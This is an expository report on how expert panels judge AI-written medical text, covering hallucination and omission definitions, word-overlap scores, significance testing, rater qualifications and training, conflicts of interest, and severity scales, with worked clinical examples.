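# Expert Panels Judging AI-Written Medical Text: Preferences, Severity Ratings and Agreement Statistics

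## The texts, the errors and the basic panel study

In an expert panel study of AI-written medical text, a panel of several people, usually clinicians or trained annotators, judges what a language model has written. The panel's members are called raters, and each thing they judge, such as a summary, a pair of summaries or a single sentence, is called an item. Researchers run these studies because language models now draft documents that doctors sign and patients act on, and automatic scores are poor at separating safe documents from dangerous ones.

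The texts include discharge summaries, visit notes and chatbot answers to patients. A discharge summary, written when a patient leaves hospital, covers both the stay and the care that should follow. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, treat this dual purpose as the main difficulty in grading it. A visit note records a single consultation, and software that listens in and drafts the note is called an ambient scribe. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes, counting only errors that AI reviewers had tried and failed to refute. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot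 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, including practical questions about finding a doctor and the cost of care.

These texts differ in what a rater can check them against. The rater can compare a discharge summary with the earlier hospital notes, and a visit note with the conversation during the visit. This report calls those notes or that conversation the source note. A chatbot answer usually has no source note, so the rater has to rely on medical knowledge or look things up.

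### A headache note and its summary

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that drafts clinical summaries and then checks them for unsupported passages. Its appendix contains a short example with many errors. According to the source note, the patient was in good health until 10 days ago, when "he" developed gradually worsening headaches. A CT scan showed a mass inside the skull. It also showed a spot beside the throat, on the left, that was only partly visible and was probably an enlarged lymph node. The imaging raised the possibility of a benign tumour, perhaps of nerve tissue. Pathology, the laboratory examination of the tissue, was still pending, and the patient went home on four drugs.

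The model's summary begins with a "10-year-old male", but the 10 in the source note is a number of days, and the note doesn't give the patient's age. The next sentence misidentifies the mass in the skull as the lymph node and describes the lymph node as a sign of metastasis, the spread of a cancer from elsewhere in the body. The source note doesn't mention metastasis. The summary then gives the pathology result as a benign neurogenic tumour, although the result was still pending. The list of drugs is correct.

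The age, the merged findings, the metastasis and the settled tumour diagnosis are hallucinations because the source note does not support them. An unsupported statement may still be true; this patient may have had cancer, but nobody could have learned that from the source note. Where there is no source note, a hallucination is a medically false statement. Researchers also define hallucinations in different ways, which changes how many they count.

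The tumour shows that a hallucination can start from something in the source note. According to *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a summary can keep a possible diagnosis as possible, turn it into a confirmed one, or drop it. Here the note gave a benign tumour with a question mark, and the model turned it into a diagnosis. If the model had dropped the tumour, the error would have been an omission, meaning that the AI text leaves out clinically relevant information in the source note. The headache summary also omits the ten-day history and the fact that the scan showed the lymph node only in part.

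To find hallucinations, a rater looks for each statement in the summary in the source note. To find omissions, the rater checks the source note against the summary and has to judge what matters. A summary with no hallucinations can still omit almost everything in the note. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study in a Dutch academic hospital, found low completeness scores for 6.8% of the AI summaries and attributed them to omissions rather than fabrications.

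Automatic checking can go wrong even on a note this short. Piya and Beheshti's detector caught the errors about the age, the metastasis and the premature tumour diagnosis. But it also gave the patient's sex as unspecified, although the source note uses "he", and it did not list the confusion of the mass in the skull with the node beside the throat.

### Why word overlap falls short

The cheapest way to grade a summary is to have a computer count the words it shares with a reference, a text that a doctor wrote for the same patient. ROUGE-1 is the simplest score of this type. It combines the fraction of the AI text's words that also occur in the reference with the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the AI text. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives a formula that works out to twice the number of shared words divided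 by the total number of words in both texts, so identical texts score 1.

Suppose the reference is "Pathology is pending and metastasis has not been confirmed", which has nine words. An AI text that drops only the word "not" has eight words, all of them in the reference, so it scores 16/17, or 0.94. Another AI text, "Biopsy result is pending, with no confirmed metastasis", means the same as the reference and also has eight words. Only four of them are in the reference, so it scores 8/17, or 0.47, which is half the score of the text with the dangerous error.

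In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on whole notes by planting one defect at a time in 40 reference notes from a public collection and recording how far ROUGE-1 fell from a perfect score. An invented normal examination finding lowered the score by 0.016, a deleted qualifying phrase by 0.007 and a swapped patient sex by 0.004. Moving a sentence from the treatment plan into the patient's history did not change the score, because all the words were still there. Deleting 15% of the words at random lowered it by 0.081. Gupta and colleagues work for a company that sells a scribe and were arguing for their own grading method, but the weakness they measured follows from how ROUGE-1 is calculated.

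More elaborate scores compare numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves, but they can still fall as much for harmless changes as for serious errors. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested one such score, BERTScore, on reports of spine MRI scans. It fell by 6.6% when they reversed a diagnosis and by 5.3% when they moved it to the wrong vertebra. It also fell by 6.6% for harmless paraphrase and by 11.5% for superficial changes of structure.

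The reference is also an imperfect standard. Dua and colleagues broke the doctors' discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts and found support for only 18.8% of them in the earlier notes. Much of the rest may be good medicine, such as decisions the doctor made on the day of discharge. But a model that saw only the earlier notes and reproduced every supported fact would still miss about four fifths of the reference. References contain plain errors too. Clinicians reviewed the 40 notes that Gupta and colleagues used and confirmed a hallucinated sentence in 32. One note recorded an examination of the left wrist for a patient who had come in with pain in the right arm.

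Word-overlap scores do sometimes track clinicians' preferences. For reports on cone-beam CT scans, *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) found moderate correlations between the two, of 0.53 to 0.56 in size, where 1 would be perfect. For medical safety the correlations were 0.45 to 0.48, and the paper still judged expert scoring essential for safety and correctness. In transcripts of patients' conversations, *WER is Unaware* (2025) found that word-overlap scores were the worst of the scores it tested at separating safe errors from high-impact ones. These findings are compatible. In a batch of reports of very mixed quality, the bad ones will tend to share fewer words with the reference, so overlap is some guide to general quality, but it hardly helps to detect one dangerously wrong word in an otherwise good report.

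### How a panel study runs

Researchers first choose source notes, and this choice limits what they can conclude. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, randomly sampled the records of 200 patients from 11 specialties in fixed proportions. They excluded psychiatry notes, so their results are weak evidence about summaries of psychiatric care.

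Next, researchers generate the texts with one system or with several they want to compare. Croxford and colleagues used three language models. They were testing a rating form and needed bad summaries as well as good ones, so in some prompts they told the models to make mistakes.

Researchers then usually remove the labels showing where each text came from and shuffle the order. A rater who knows which summary came from the researchers' new system may go easy on it, and one who always reads it second may judge it differently for that reason alone. When Fox and colleagues had a physician check 21 of their verified errors, they also mixed in nine candidate errors that their AI reviewers had rejected, so that the physician could not assume every item had passed review.

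Recruiting raters includes training them and deciding how much work each will do. Panels vary widely in size and qualifications. Croxford and colleagues used seven physicians, who trained on three worked cases and then scored three more on their own before the evaluation began. The team had calculated that it needed at least five raters, each completing 84 evaluations. The panel produced 779 evaluations at a median of roughly ten minutes each, or well over 100 hours of physicians' time. The time required partly explains why many panels are small.

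The raters then give their judgments, which take three basic forms.

- **Forced choice.** The rater sees two texts and has to pick one, for instance the one with more hallucinations, with no option for a tie. The result is a count of raters on each side.
- **Severity rating.** The rater gives each text a score on an ordered scale, often from 1 (no hallucinations) to 5 (severe ones). The scores have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.
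- **Error marking.** The rater goes through a text piece by piece and marks each piece that contains an error, as Cecil and Freedman's raters did section by section. This takes longer, but it shows where the errors are.

Piya and Beheshti combined these forms by asking 23 raters for a forced choice and two severity ratings on each of three clinical notes.

Last, the researchers test whether the judgments could easily have come about by luck.

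### Testing the result

Suppose somebody tosses a coin eight times, gets seven heads, and wants to know whether the coin is biased. A statistical test starts by assuming that nothing unusual is going on, which here means that the coin is fair. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred, if the null hypothesis is true.

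For eight tosses, we can find the p-value by counting. A fair coin can produce 256 equally likely sequences. Eight of them contain exactly seven heads, because the single tail can fall in any of eight places, and one contains eight heads. Nine sequences out of 256 give a p-value of 0.035. This is a one-sided test because it counts only results with unusually many heads. A two-sided test also counts seven or eight tails, which would have been just as strange, so the p-value doubles to 0.070.

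By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The same eight tosses are therefore significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided test, which is why researchers should choose the test before they see the data. In a panel study, each rater's forced choice replaces a toss, and the null hypothesis is that raters are equally likely to pick either text. A one-sided test makes sense only if a preference for the "wrong" text would not count as a finding. The comparison with tosses also assumes that raters do not influence one another.

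A p-value of 0.035 does not mean that the coin has a 3.5% chance of being fair, and it does not measure how biased the coin is. To estimate the bias, researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values for the true rate that fit the data reasonably well. The method behind a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true value in at least about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For seven heads in eight tosses, one standard method gives an interval from 47% to almost 100%, which still includes a fair coin's rate of 50%. With 70 heads in 80 tosses, the observed share is the same 87.5%, but the interval narrows to roughly 78% to 94%.

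Small panels produce wide confidence intervals even when the raters are nearly unanimous. In the study by Fox and colleagues, a physician who was also an author of the paper checked 21 errors and upheld 20 (95.2%, interval 77.3% to 99.2%). An outside clinician upheld all 12 errors they checked, but the lower bound was still 75.8%.

### Agreement, correctness and reach

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the panel's choices. It does not show whether the raters agree about particular items, whether they are right, or whether other raters and texts would give the same result.

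The headache summary shows that these questions are separate. If ten raters all followed the automatic detector and marked the patient's sex as unsupported, they would agree perfectly and all be wrong. Someone would have to check the source note, which refers to the patient as "he", to find the error. If a thousand raters all spotted the invented metastasis, that would be excellent evidence of how readers judge this summary, but almost no evidence of how the same model would summarize a note on heart failure.

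## Who counts as an expert rater

Papers on AI-written medical text often call their raters "medical experts", but these raters range from surgeons with 15 years of practice to people with a first degree in a health subject. It helps to define a rater as an expert on a particular question if they have the abilities needed to answer it correctly. For medical text, these are mainly clinical knowledge, familiarity with the specialty, and care in checking a text against its source note.

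The headache summary shows that a rater can have one of these abilities without the others. Anyone who reads closely can see that the 10 in the source note means days, not years. A rater needs some anatomy to notice that the summary confuses a mass in the skull with a lymph node beside the throat. Experience looking after patients with such tumours helps a rater judge what could happen if a surgeon took the pending pathology result as final. A neurosurgeon who skims the summary may miss the wrong age, and may also accept the diagnosis of a benign tumour because it is a reasonable guess from the scan. A careful proofreader could catch both errors without knowing which is worse.

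Very senior specialists can agree closely on one question and much less on another. Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, studied chatbot answers about bone stress injuries, a type of overuse damage common in runners. They hand-picked five raters from orthopaedic surgery, sports medicine, physiotherapy and radiology, each with at least 15 years' experience. The raters' chance-corrected agreement, which counts only agreement beyond what luck would produce and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84 for accuracy but 0.29 for potential for harm. Gandini and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that judging harm depends on context and on each clinician's background. The rating form may also have contributed, because it used a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) for every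 quality, and a rater could easily take a 5 for "harm" to mean very harmful.

### What published panels look like

In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies that used human raters. Most had 20 raters or fewer, and only three had more than 50. Most also covered 100 AI outputs or fewer, and studies with more raters tended to have fewer outputs. Studies of clinical decision support, where an error can quickly reach a patient, had a median of only two raters. Tam and colleagues suggest that this work needs highly qualified people, who are hard to find and expensive. The largest study in the review instead used online workers to judge 2,995 sentences, and assigned seven to each sentence because the researchers could not control how well the workers read.

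In the review, only 41 studies (29%) explicitly blinded their raters, meaning they kept them from knowing where a text came from. Raters knew the source in 20 studies, and the other 80 gave no information about blinding. The true share of blinded studies could therefore be anywhere from 29% to about 85%.

Panels in newer studies are still small. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) covers 71 studies published between 2023 and July 2025, 26 on clinical uses and 45 on public health uses such as patient education. The table combines the two groups.

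| Who was on the panel | 1–2 raters | 3–5 raters | 6 or more raters | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 20 | 17 | 14 | 51 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clinicians and non-clinicians | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Non-clinicians only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Composition or specialty not reported | – | – | – | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 25 | 21 | 71 |

Two thirds of the studies (47 of 71) had five raters or fewer, and 20 studies relied on one or two clinicians from a single specialty. A single specialty is a sensible choice when the texts belong to it, as when urologists check answers about kidney stones. But the readers of a discharge summary include family doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and a panel of hospital specialists may not notice what those readers need. None of the 26 clinical studies had a panel of both clinicians and non-clinicians.

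These counts mostly describe panels that judged chatbot answers. Of the 71 studies, 70 tested ChatGPT, and help with clinical documentation first appears as a use in 2025.

Yang and colleagues also found mismatches between raters and criteria, such as clinicians scoring how empathetic an answer was or how well it suited patients. Patients are better judges than doctors of whether they can follow medical advice. The review lists 20 public health studies that scored how understandable the answers were, and in at least 14 of them all the raters were clinicians. By the definition above, those panels were expert on accuracy but probably not on clarity.

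### Where the raters come from

For clinical tasks, most studies in Tam and colleagues' review recruited raters from a single institution. Researchers' own coworkers are easy to reach, have known qualifications, and may already have permission to read patient records. But they also share local habits, so a summary that follows their hospital's conventions may look right to all of them and still puzzle a doctor elsewhere. Raters who work alongside the system's developers may also want the system to succeed.

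Researchers can also recruit raters they don't know through online platforms. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) hired 30 raters at $18 an hour through Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. The raters had to be native English speakers in the UK with at least a first degree in health or medicine, but they did not have to be practising. The researchers divided 500 answers to health questions into ten batches of 50 and gave each batch to three raters. The raters had two hours per batch, or 2.4 minutes per answer, to decide whether each answer contained a hallucination, name the type, give a reason and copy out the hallucinated words. The answers had no source note, so the raters relied on what they knew and on reference sites such as the National Health Service's.

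The health graduates did better than laypeople, but a degree was far from enough to make them reliable. Agarwal and colleagues gave the same task to 30 people without any health background. On questions that medical experts had written, the graduates classified 81% of the answers correctly and the laypeople 67%. On questions about medication, the figures were 73% and 58%. On longer questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, they were 59% and 51%.

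Medical students near the end of their training also serve as expert raters. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used two sixth-year students in Germany who had passed their second state examination and were working in a hospital. The students marked every hallucination in 200 summaries written for patients, half by doctors and half by language models. They first trained on twelve examples. Two introduced the task, and the students labelled the other ten separately, in two rounds of five, and discussed them.

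Each student took about 18 minutes to annotate a doctor-written summary and about 12 minutes to annotate a model-written one, even though the source notes were short and five model-written summaries shared each note. The two students agreed fairly well on how many hallucinations a summary contained, with an alpha (another measure of chance-corrected agreement) of 0.63 for the doctors' summaries and 0.83 for the models'. They agreed much less on where the hallucinations were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the passages they marked was 0.48 for the doctors' summaries and 0.44 for the models'.

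The two students then settled their differences by discussion. The final list for the model-written summaries had 114 hallucinations. Both students had independently found the same 59% of these, and one had found 70% in total and the other 89%. The discussion also removed about a third of the original marks made by the student who had found 70%. A study with only one of these raters would have reported a noticeably different set of errors, and readers could not have detected the problem from its data.

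Practising clinicians from several institutions are harder to organise. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, recruited 33 from three Belgian hospitals and two associations of family doctors. Thirty-one finished: 16 hospital specialists, 13 family doctors and two other health professionals. Each judged 30 summaries of discharge letters and answered 96 questions per summary, or 2,880 questions per person. The institutions received payment for their clinicians' time that did not depend on the answers.

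A panel like this makes it possible to test whether specialty affects ratings. Deschepper and colleagues found no significant difference between the overall ratings of specialists and family doctors, but with so few raters, the test could have missed a large one. The confidence interval for the specialists' odds of giving a higher rating runs from a third of the family doctors' odds to 1.4 times those odds.

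Startups now contract with medical doctors, lawyers and PhD holders to grade AI models' answers, as Hornstein and Weinberg describe in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. One of them, Mercor, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and advertises average pay of $86 an hour across all fields, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor's page *Physician (Generalist) is no longer accepting applications* lists a rate of $115 to $150 an hour and directs doctors to a standing pool. The company requires a medical degree, an active licence and certification in a specialty, though it also welcomes doctors in the final year of specialty training, who are usually not yet certified. Applicants take an AI interview of about 20 minutes, and the company then verifies their licence and background.

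Such checks establish more than a degree does, and they are expensive. Agarwal and colleagues' health graduates spent 60 hours rating, which cost about $1,080 at $18 an hour. The same hours would cost $6,900 to $9,000 at Mercor's advertised rates for physicians.

Commercial screening is not always so strict. Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026; roughly, "The doctors who train large models can't go on") is based on interviews with three people in China who had left such jobs. One, who had a master's degree in neurosurgery, earned 13,000 yuan a month grading a health chatbot, compared with about 5,000 at a community clinic. This rater was hired after three interviews in one day and thought a new medical graduate could have passed them with a little preparation. Another had labelled hospital records for an AI company for three years and was still planning to take the medical licensing exam. Three people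 are too few to show what is typical, but their accounts are a reason to ask what a company means when it says that doctors graded its system.

### How researchers check their raters

Researchers check raters before, during and after the work, because a qualified rater may still misunderstand the rating form or not pay attention.

Tam and colleagues recommend training all raters before the evaluation begins. The raters score a small first batch (ten outputs in one worked example), discuss their differences and revise the instructions, repeating this until they reach a set level of agreement, such as 0.7 on kappa, the most common measure of chance-corrected agreement. This training clears up misunderstandings, but it can also teach raters to make the same mistake. If the most senior rater persuades the others to accept unsupported diagnoses that are plausible, agreement will rise and the panel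 will miss more hallucinations.

Instructions without practice may not be enough. Deschepper and colleagues gave their clinicians a manual, a live demonstration with a recording, a question-and-answer session, and email and telephone support. Many still did not mark errors as instructed, and the researchers could not analyse those explanations. Yang and colleagues found studies whose authors complained of too little training, raters who read the same criterion differently, and neighbouring scale points that raters could not tell apart.

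Raters can meet during the work to compare their scores, which is known as calibration. At the company where the neurosurgery graduate in Yicai's report worked, two people scored each conversation and agreed on a joint verdict, which a team leader then reviewed. But there was an unwritten rule against giving full marks too often. If raters broke it, the leader sent the work back, so they looked for faults in answers they already thought were good. Scores from such a team are a poor measure of how good a system is in absolute terms. They might still show which of two systems is better, although the rule would understate the lead of a system that deserved full marks.

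Attention checks are questions that anyone who is reading will get right, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. Agarwal and colleagues scattered them through the task and accepted work only from raters who passed them all. A team member also reviewed the work's quality before the raters were paid. These precautions catch people who click at random, but not attentive raters who lack the necessary knowledge. Manual review can also introduce bias if the reviewer rejects people for disagreeing with the expected answers.

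Researchers can also score raters against an answer key, meaning labels they treat as correct, but the scores are only as reliable as the key. Agarwal and colleagues built theirs by telling an older language model, GPT-3.5, which type of hallucination, if any, to put into each answer. They then compared the health graduates' judgments with these labels and took the average kappa of 0.83 as confirmation that the labels were sound. Yet the same graduates matched the key on only 59% to 81% of answers. Kappa cannot exceed the share of matching answers, so these figures cannot describe the same comparison.

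About three quarters of the answers were meant to contain a hallucination. A rater who marked every answer as a hallucination would have scored around 75%, at least as high as the graduates scored on two of the three sets of questions. Some of the graduates' low scores may be due to the answer key. One question asked what damage hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken eardrum, and the key lists this reply as a hallucination: "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." The reply is useless but not false, so a knowledgeable rater could reasonably have marked it as free of hallucination.

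After collecting the ratings, researchers can look for raters who are unusually lenient or harsh. Suppose five people rate the same ten summaries for severity from 1 to 5. If four of them have averages between 2.1 and 2.4 and the fifth has an average of 3.8, the fifth is using the scale differently. This has little effect on a comparison of two systems as long as everyone rates every summary, because the harsh rater marks both systems down. It matters much more when each rater sees different summaries, since one system may look worse only because more of its summaries went to the harsh rater.

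Deschepper and colleagues compared every pair of clinicians to look for outliers and found that one of the 31 agreed noticeably less with the rest. This person had started and finished late, which may have been part of the reason. The researchers kept the ratings because removing them made no significant difference to overall reliability. Researchers should set exclusion rules before anyone sees the results, so that they can't drop raters whose scores weaken the finding. A rater who is the only one to notice a dangerous error will also look like an outlier.

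### Authors who rate their own system

Researchers who rate their own system have a conflict of interest, however well qualified they are. This can bias even honest raters, because they know what the system was supposed to write and may read that meaning into a vague sentence.

The two students in Hegselmann and colleagues' study also co-authored the paper. They had marked the hallucinations in the doctors' summaries, and the team removed these before using the summaries to train Llama 2, a language model. The students then counted the hallucinations in the model's output. The average fell from 2.60 per summary with the original training data to 1.55 with the cleaned data, as the team had hoped.

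The team shuffled the summaries so that the students could not tell which model had written each one. But summaries from GPT-4, another model in the study, were about 60% longer than Llama 2's, so the students could probably have guessed which of the two they were reading. The main result depends on a comparison between the two versions of Llama 2, whose summaries were almost the same length, at 98 and 96 words on average. The conflict is therefore less worrying here than it would be in a comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4. Gandini and colleagues went further and removed stock openings, closing phrases and reference lists from the chatbot answers, but still warned that raters might recognise a model by its tables or wordiness.

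A stronger safeguard is to have an outsider rate at least a sample. Fox and colleagues, for example, had a clinician outside their team check 12 of the errors they had found in scribes' notes. A finding is also more credible when it goes against the researchers' interests, as when they report that their own system made many serious errors. Paid contractors can have a milder conflict of interest if the system's developer chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them.

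### A few medical graduates on a large panel

Suppose a panel of 20 has four people with medical degrees and 16 with degrees in other subjects. Whether it counts as an expert panel depends on the task. It could count as one for finding a wrong age or a drug that isn't in the source note, provided all 20 have shown on practice items that they can find such errors. A medical degree adds little to that task, and 20 careful readers will probably catch more of these errors than two hurried doctors.

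A panel of four medical graduates and 16 raters without medical training is not an expert panel for judging how dangerous an error is, because the 16 would dominate the result. If all four graduates gave an error the top severity rating of 5 and the other 16 gave it a 2, the average would be 2.6. That average alone would not show that every medically trained rater had chosen the top of the scale. In a forced choice, the four could all agree and still be outvoted 16 to 4.

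Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the disagreement, but four people are too few to prove much. If raters were equally likely to pick either text, all four would pick a given one with a probability of 1 in 16, or 0.063, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.125. Even a unanimous choice would therefore miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The four may also differ in what they know, since one could be a practising neurosurgeon and another could have left medicine after graduating. An accurate description of this panel would be "twenty graduates, four of them in medicine" rather than "20 medical experts".

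## What counts as a hallucination and how its severity is rated

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Under a literal definition, it is anything the source note does not state. A clinical definition also allows statements that a trained clinician could soundly infer from the note. The choice of definition can change a system's reported hallucination rate severalfold. Researchers also rate how serious each hallucination is, but their severity scales do not all measure the same thing.

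### Literal and clinical definitions

Piya and Beheshti gave their automatic detector a literal definition. It must find explicit and unambiguous support for every statement, and it may not rely on clinical knowledge or plausible inference. The main advantage of this rule is that raters don't have to decide which inferences are sound, so a proofreader and a neurosurgeon can apply it in much the same way. It also catches errors that seem medically sound, such as the benign tumour in the headache summary. A doctor who reads the summary later cannot tell which statements came from the record.

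Both definitions concern faithfulness to the source note, so a true statement can still be a hallucination if the note does not support it. Under Croxford and colleagues' rating form, repeating a doctor's mistake from the note does not count as a hallucination.

The argument for the clinical definition is that a visit note should contain interpretation. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by Augnito Research, includes a conversation with a man who has had burning pain in his upper abdomen for three weeks, after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The AI-written note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux. It also calls the man's blood pressure drug lisinopril, although he used the brand name Zestril.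 Because he is allergic to penicillin, it adds that any treatment for the bacterium should avoid penicillin. A strictly literal judge would mark all of these details as hallucinations, and training a system to satisfy that judge would make its notes less useful.

The same note also shows a risk in the clinical definition. The paper's example of a sound inference is "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease), but the note drops the "likely" and lists the disease as a diagnosis before any test result is back. The note also describes the patient as alert and in no acute distress, which the paper accepts as a standard phrase for a walking patient with normal vital signs, although nobody in the conversation measures vital signs. A rater who accepts standard phrases will find it hard to object when a scribe records a normal examination that never took place, as two of the products Fox and colleagues tested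 did after telephone calls.

### How the definition changes the rate

*Beyond Literal Summarization* measured how much the hallucination rate depends on the definition. The study used a language model to write a note for each of 100 transcripts of visits from a range of specialties, and an automatic judge (a language model that grades text in place of human raters) to check every claim in the notes. The judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average when told to flag anything the conversation did not state directly, and 9.1% when told to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable clinical inferences. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. In a note with 40 claims, the judge would flag about 14 hallucinations under the strict definition and about four under the looser one.

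The definition may not account for the whole drop, because the more lenient judge could also look up terms in a medical database and compared each claim with facts from the whole visit instead of only the matching part. The close match with the human rate is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, since a judge that flags nine claims in a hundred and annotators who flag ten may have flagged entirely different claims. The paper does not report how many annotators there were or how well they agreed.

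The instructions also required the judge to label something a hallucination only as a last resort, which could let real errors through. The printed note gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year). In the conversation, he gives no age and says only that he smoked for about 15 years. Both figures may have come from his chart, but neither can be soundly inferred from the conversation.

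A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined hallucination. A system with a 10% rate under a clinical definition could easily be worse than one with a 30% rate under a literal definition. Comparing systems within one study is safer because the same definition applies to all of them, but that definition can still favour some systems. Under a literal definition, a system that infers a lot will score badly even if its inferences are excellent.

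*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of summaries outside medicine, shows that the definition of a hallucination can change how models rank. Its 11 annotators marked hallucinations in summaries by ten language models and sorted them into three grades. A benign hallucination is clearly unsupported, but common sense or general knowledge makes it acceptable to a reader. A questionable one is a case where people may reasonably disagree, and an unwanted one is a clear hallucination that isn't benign. When only unwanted hallucinations were counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had them in 49% of its summaries and ranked fourth, while Phi-3-mini had them in 64% and ranked seventh. When all three grades were counted, the same annotations gave Claude a rate of 84% and Phi-3-mini 79%, which put Phi-3-mini ahead. The rates are high because the researchers chose passages on which automatic detectors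 disagreed.

### Four meanings of "severe"

A rater who calls a summary severely hallucinated may mean that it contains many errors, that its errors are far from the truth, that they are likely to hurt someone, or that a reader would not notice them. The same summary can be severe by one of these criteria and mild by another.

- Source note: A 66-year-old retired teacher came to the clinic on Tuesday morning with her daughter. They travelled by bus. Her rheumatoid arthritis is well controlled on methotrexate, 10 mg once a week. Review in three months.
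- Summary A: A 66-year-old retired nurse came to the clinic on Wednesday afternoon with her sister. They travelled by taxi. Her rheumatoid arthritis is well controlled on methotrexate, 10 mg once a week. Review in three months.
- Summary B: A 66-year-old retired teacher came to the clinic on Tuesday morning with her daughter. They travelled by bus. Her rheumatoid arthritis is well controlled on methotrexate, 10 mg once a day. Review in three months.

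Summary A has five errors (the job, the day, the time of day, the relative and the taxi), but none of them matters for her treatment. Summary B's only error could kill her, because taking methotrexate daily instead of weekly can shut down the bone marrow. It is harder to judge how far each summary is from the truth, since Summary B changes only one word but the patient would take seven times the intended dose.

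How easily a reader notices an error depends on who is reading. Anyone with the source note can find all six errors. Without it, a pharmacist would probably question a daily dose, but a relative filling the patient's pill box would not. An obvious error is also less likely to cause harm, because somebody can correct it before it reaches the patient. One rater may give such an error a low severity score because it is easy to catch, while another gives it a high score because it looks so bad.

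Suppose raters score both summaries from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe hallucination). A rater who counts errors might give A a 5 and B a 2, while a rater who considers harm might give A a 2 and B a 5. If the panel has equal numbers of each, both summaries average 3.5, although no rater thinks they are equally bad. If 15 of 23 raters count errors and the other eight consider harm, A averages 3.96 and B 3.04, which makes the harmless summary look clearly worse than the dangerous one.

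Piya and Beheshti's study made this confusion possible. Its 23 raters used the same five-point scale, with labels only at its two ends. The paper calls the result hallucination severity, but according to the caption of its results table, lower values mean fewer hallucinations. An automatic judge in the same study also scored summaries from 1 to 5, and the paper describes that score as hallucination frequency. Readers can't tell how much the human scores reflect the number of hallucinations and how much they reflect the danger those hallucinations pose.

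Asking separate questions should help, but raters may still give nearly the same answer to each. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI safety in mental health, three raters scored both the likelihood and the severity of potential harm. Each rater's average scores for likelihood and severity were nearly equal, at 4.33 and 4.32, 3.96 and 3.94, and 4.78 and 4.73. These close matches suggest that the raters largely treated the two questions as the same, although averages can match even when scores for individual responses differ.

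### What the levels mean

An anchor describes when raters should use a particular level of a scale. Many anchors describe what could happen if nobody corrects the error. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) rates an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. The researchers recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes of primary care consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled their disagreements.

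| | Sentences checked | Sentences with an error | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A study that rated only hallucinations would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

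The rate of 1.47% might also sound higher to a doctor who has to sign the notes, because the 191 hallucinations would affect 42% of the 450 notes if no note had more than one. The rate is an average over 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows. One experiment, in which the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The authors all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving, and the rate describes their development process better than it describes any finished product.

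For major errors, Asgari and colleagues also combined the likelihood of the error with its possible consequences. They rated consequences from minor to catastrophic, partly by how many patients are affected, so the death of one patient is "major" and the death of several is "catastrophic". Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, adapted this framework into a scale from 0 to 5 that doesn't count patients. On their scale, an error that could cause one death is catastrophic, so "major" errors in the two studies are not directly comparable.

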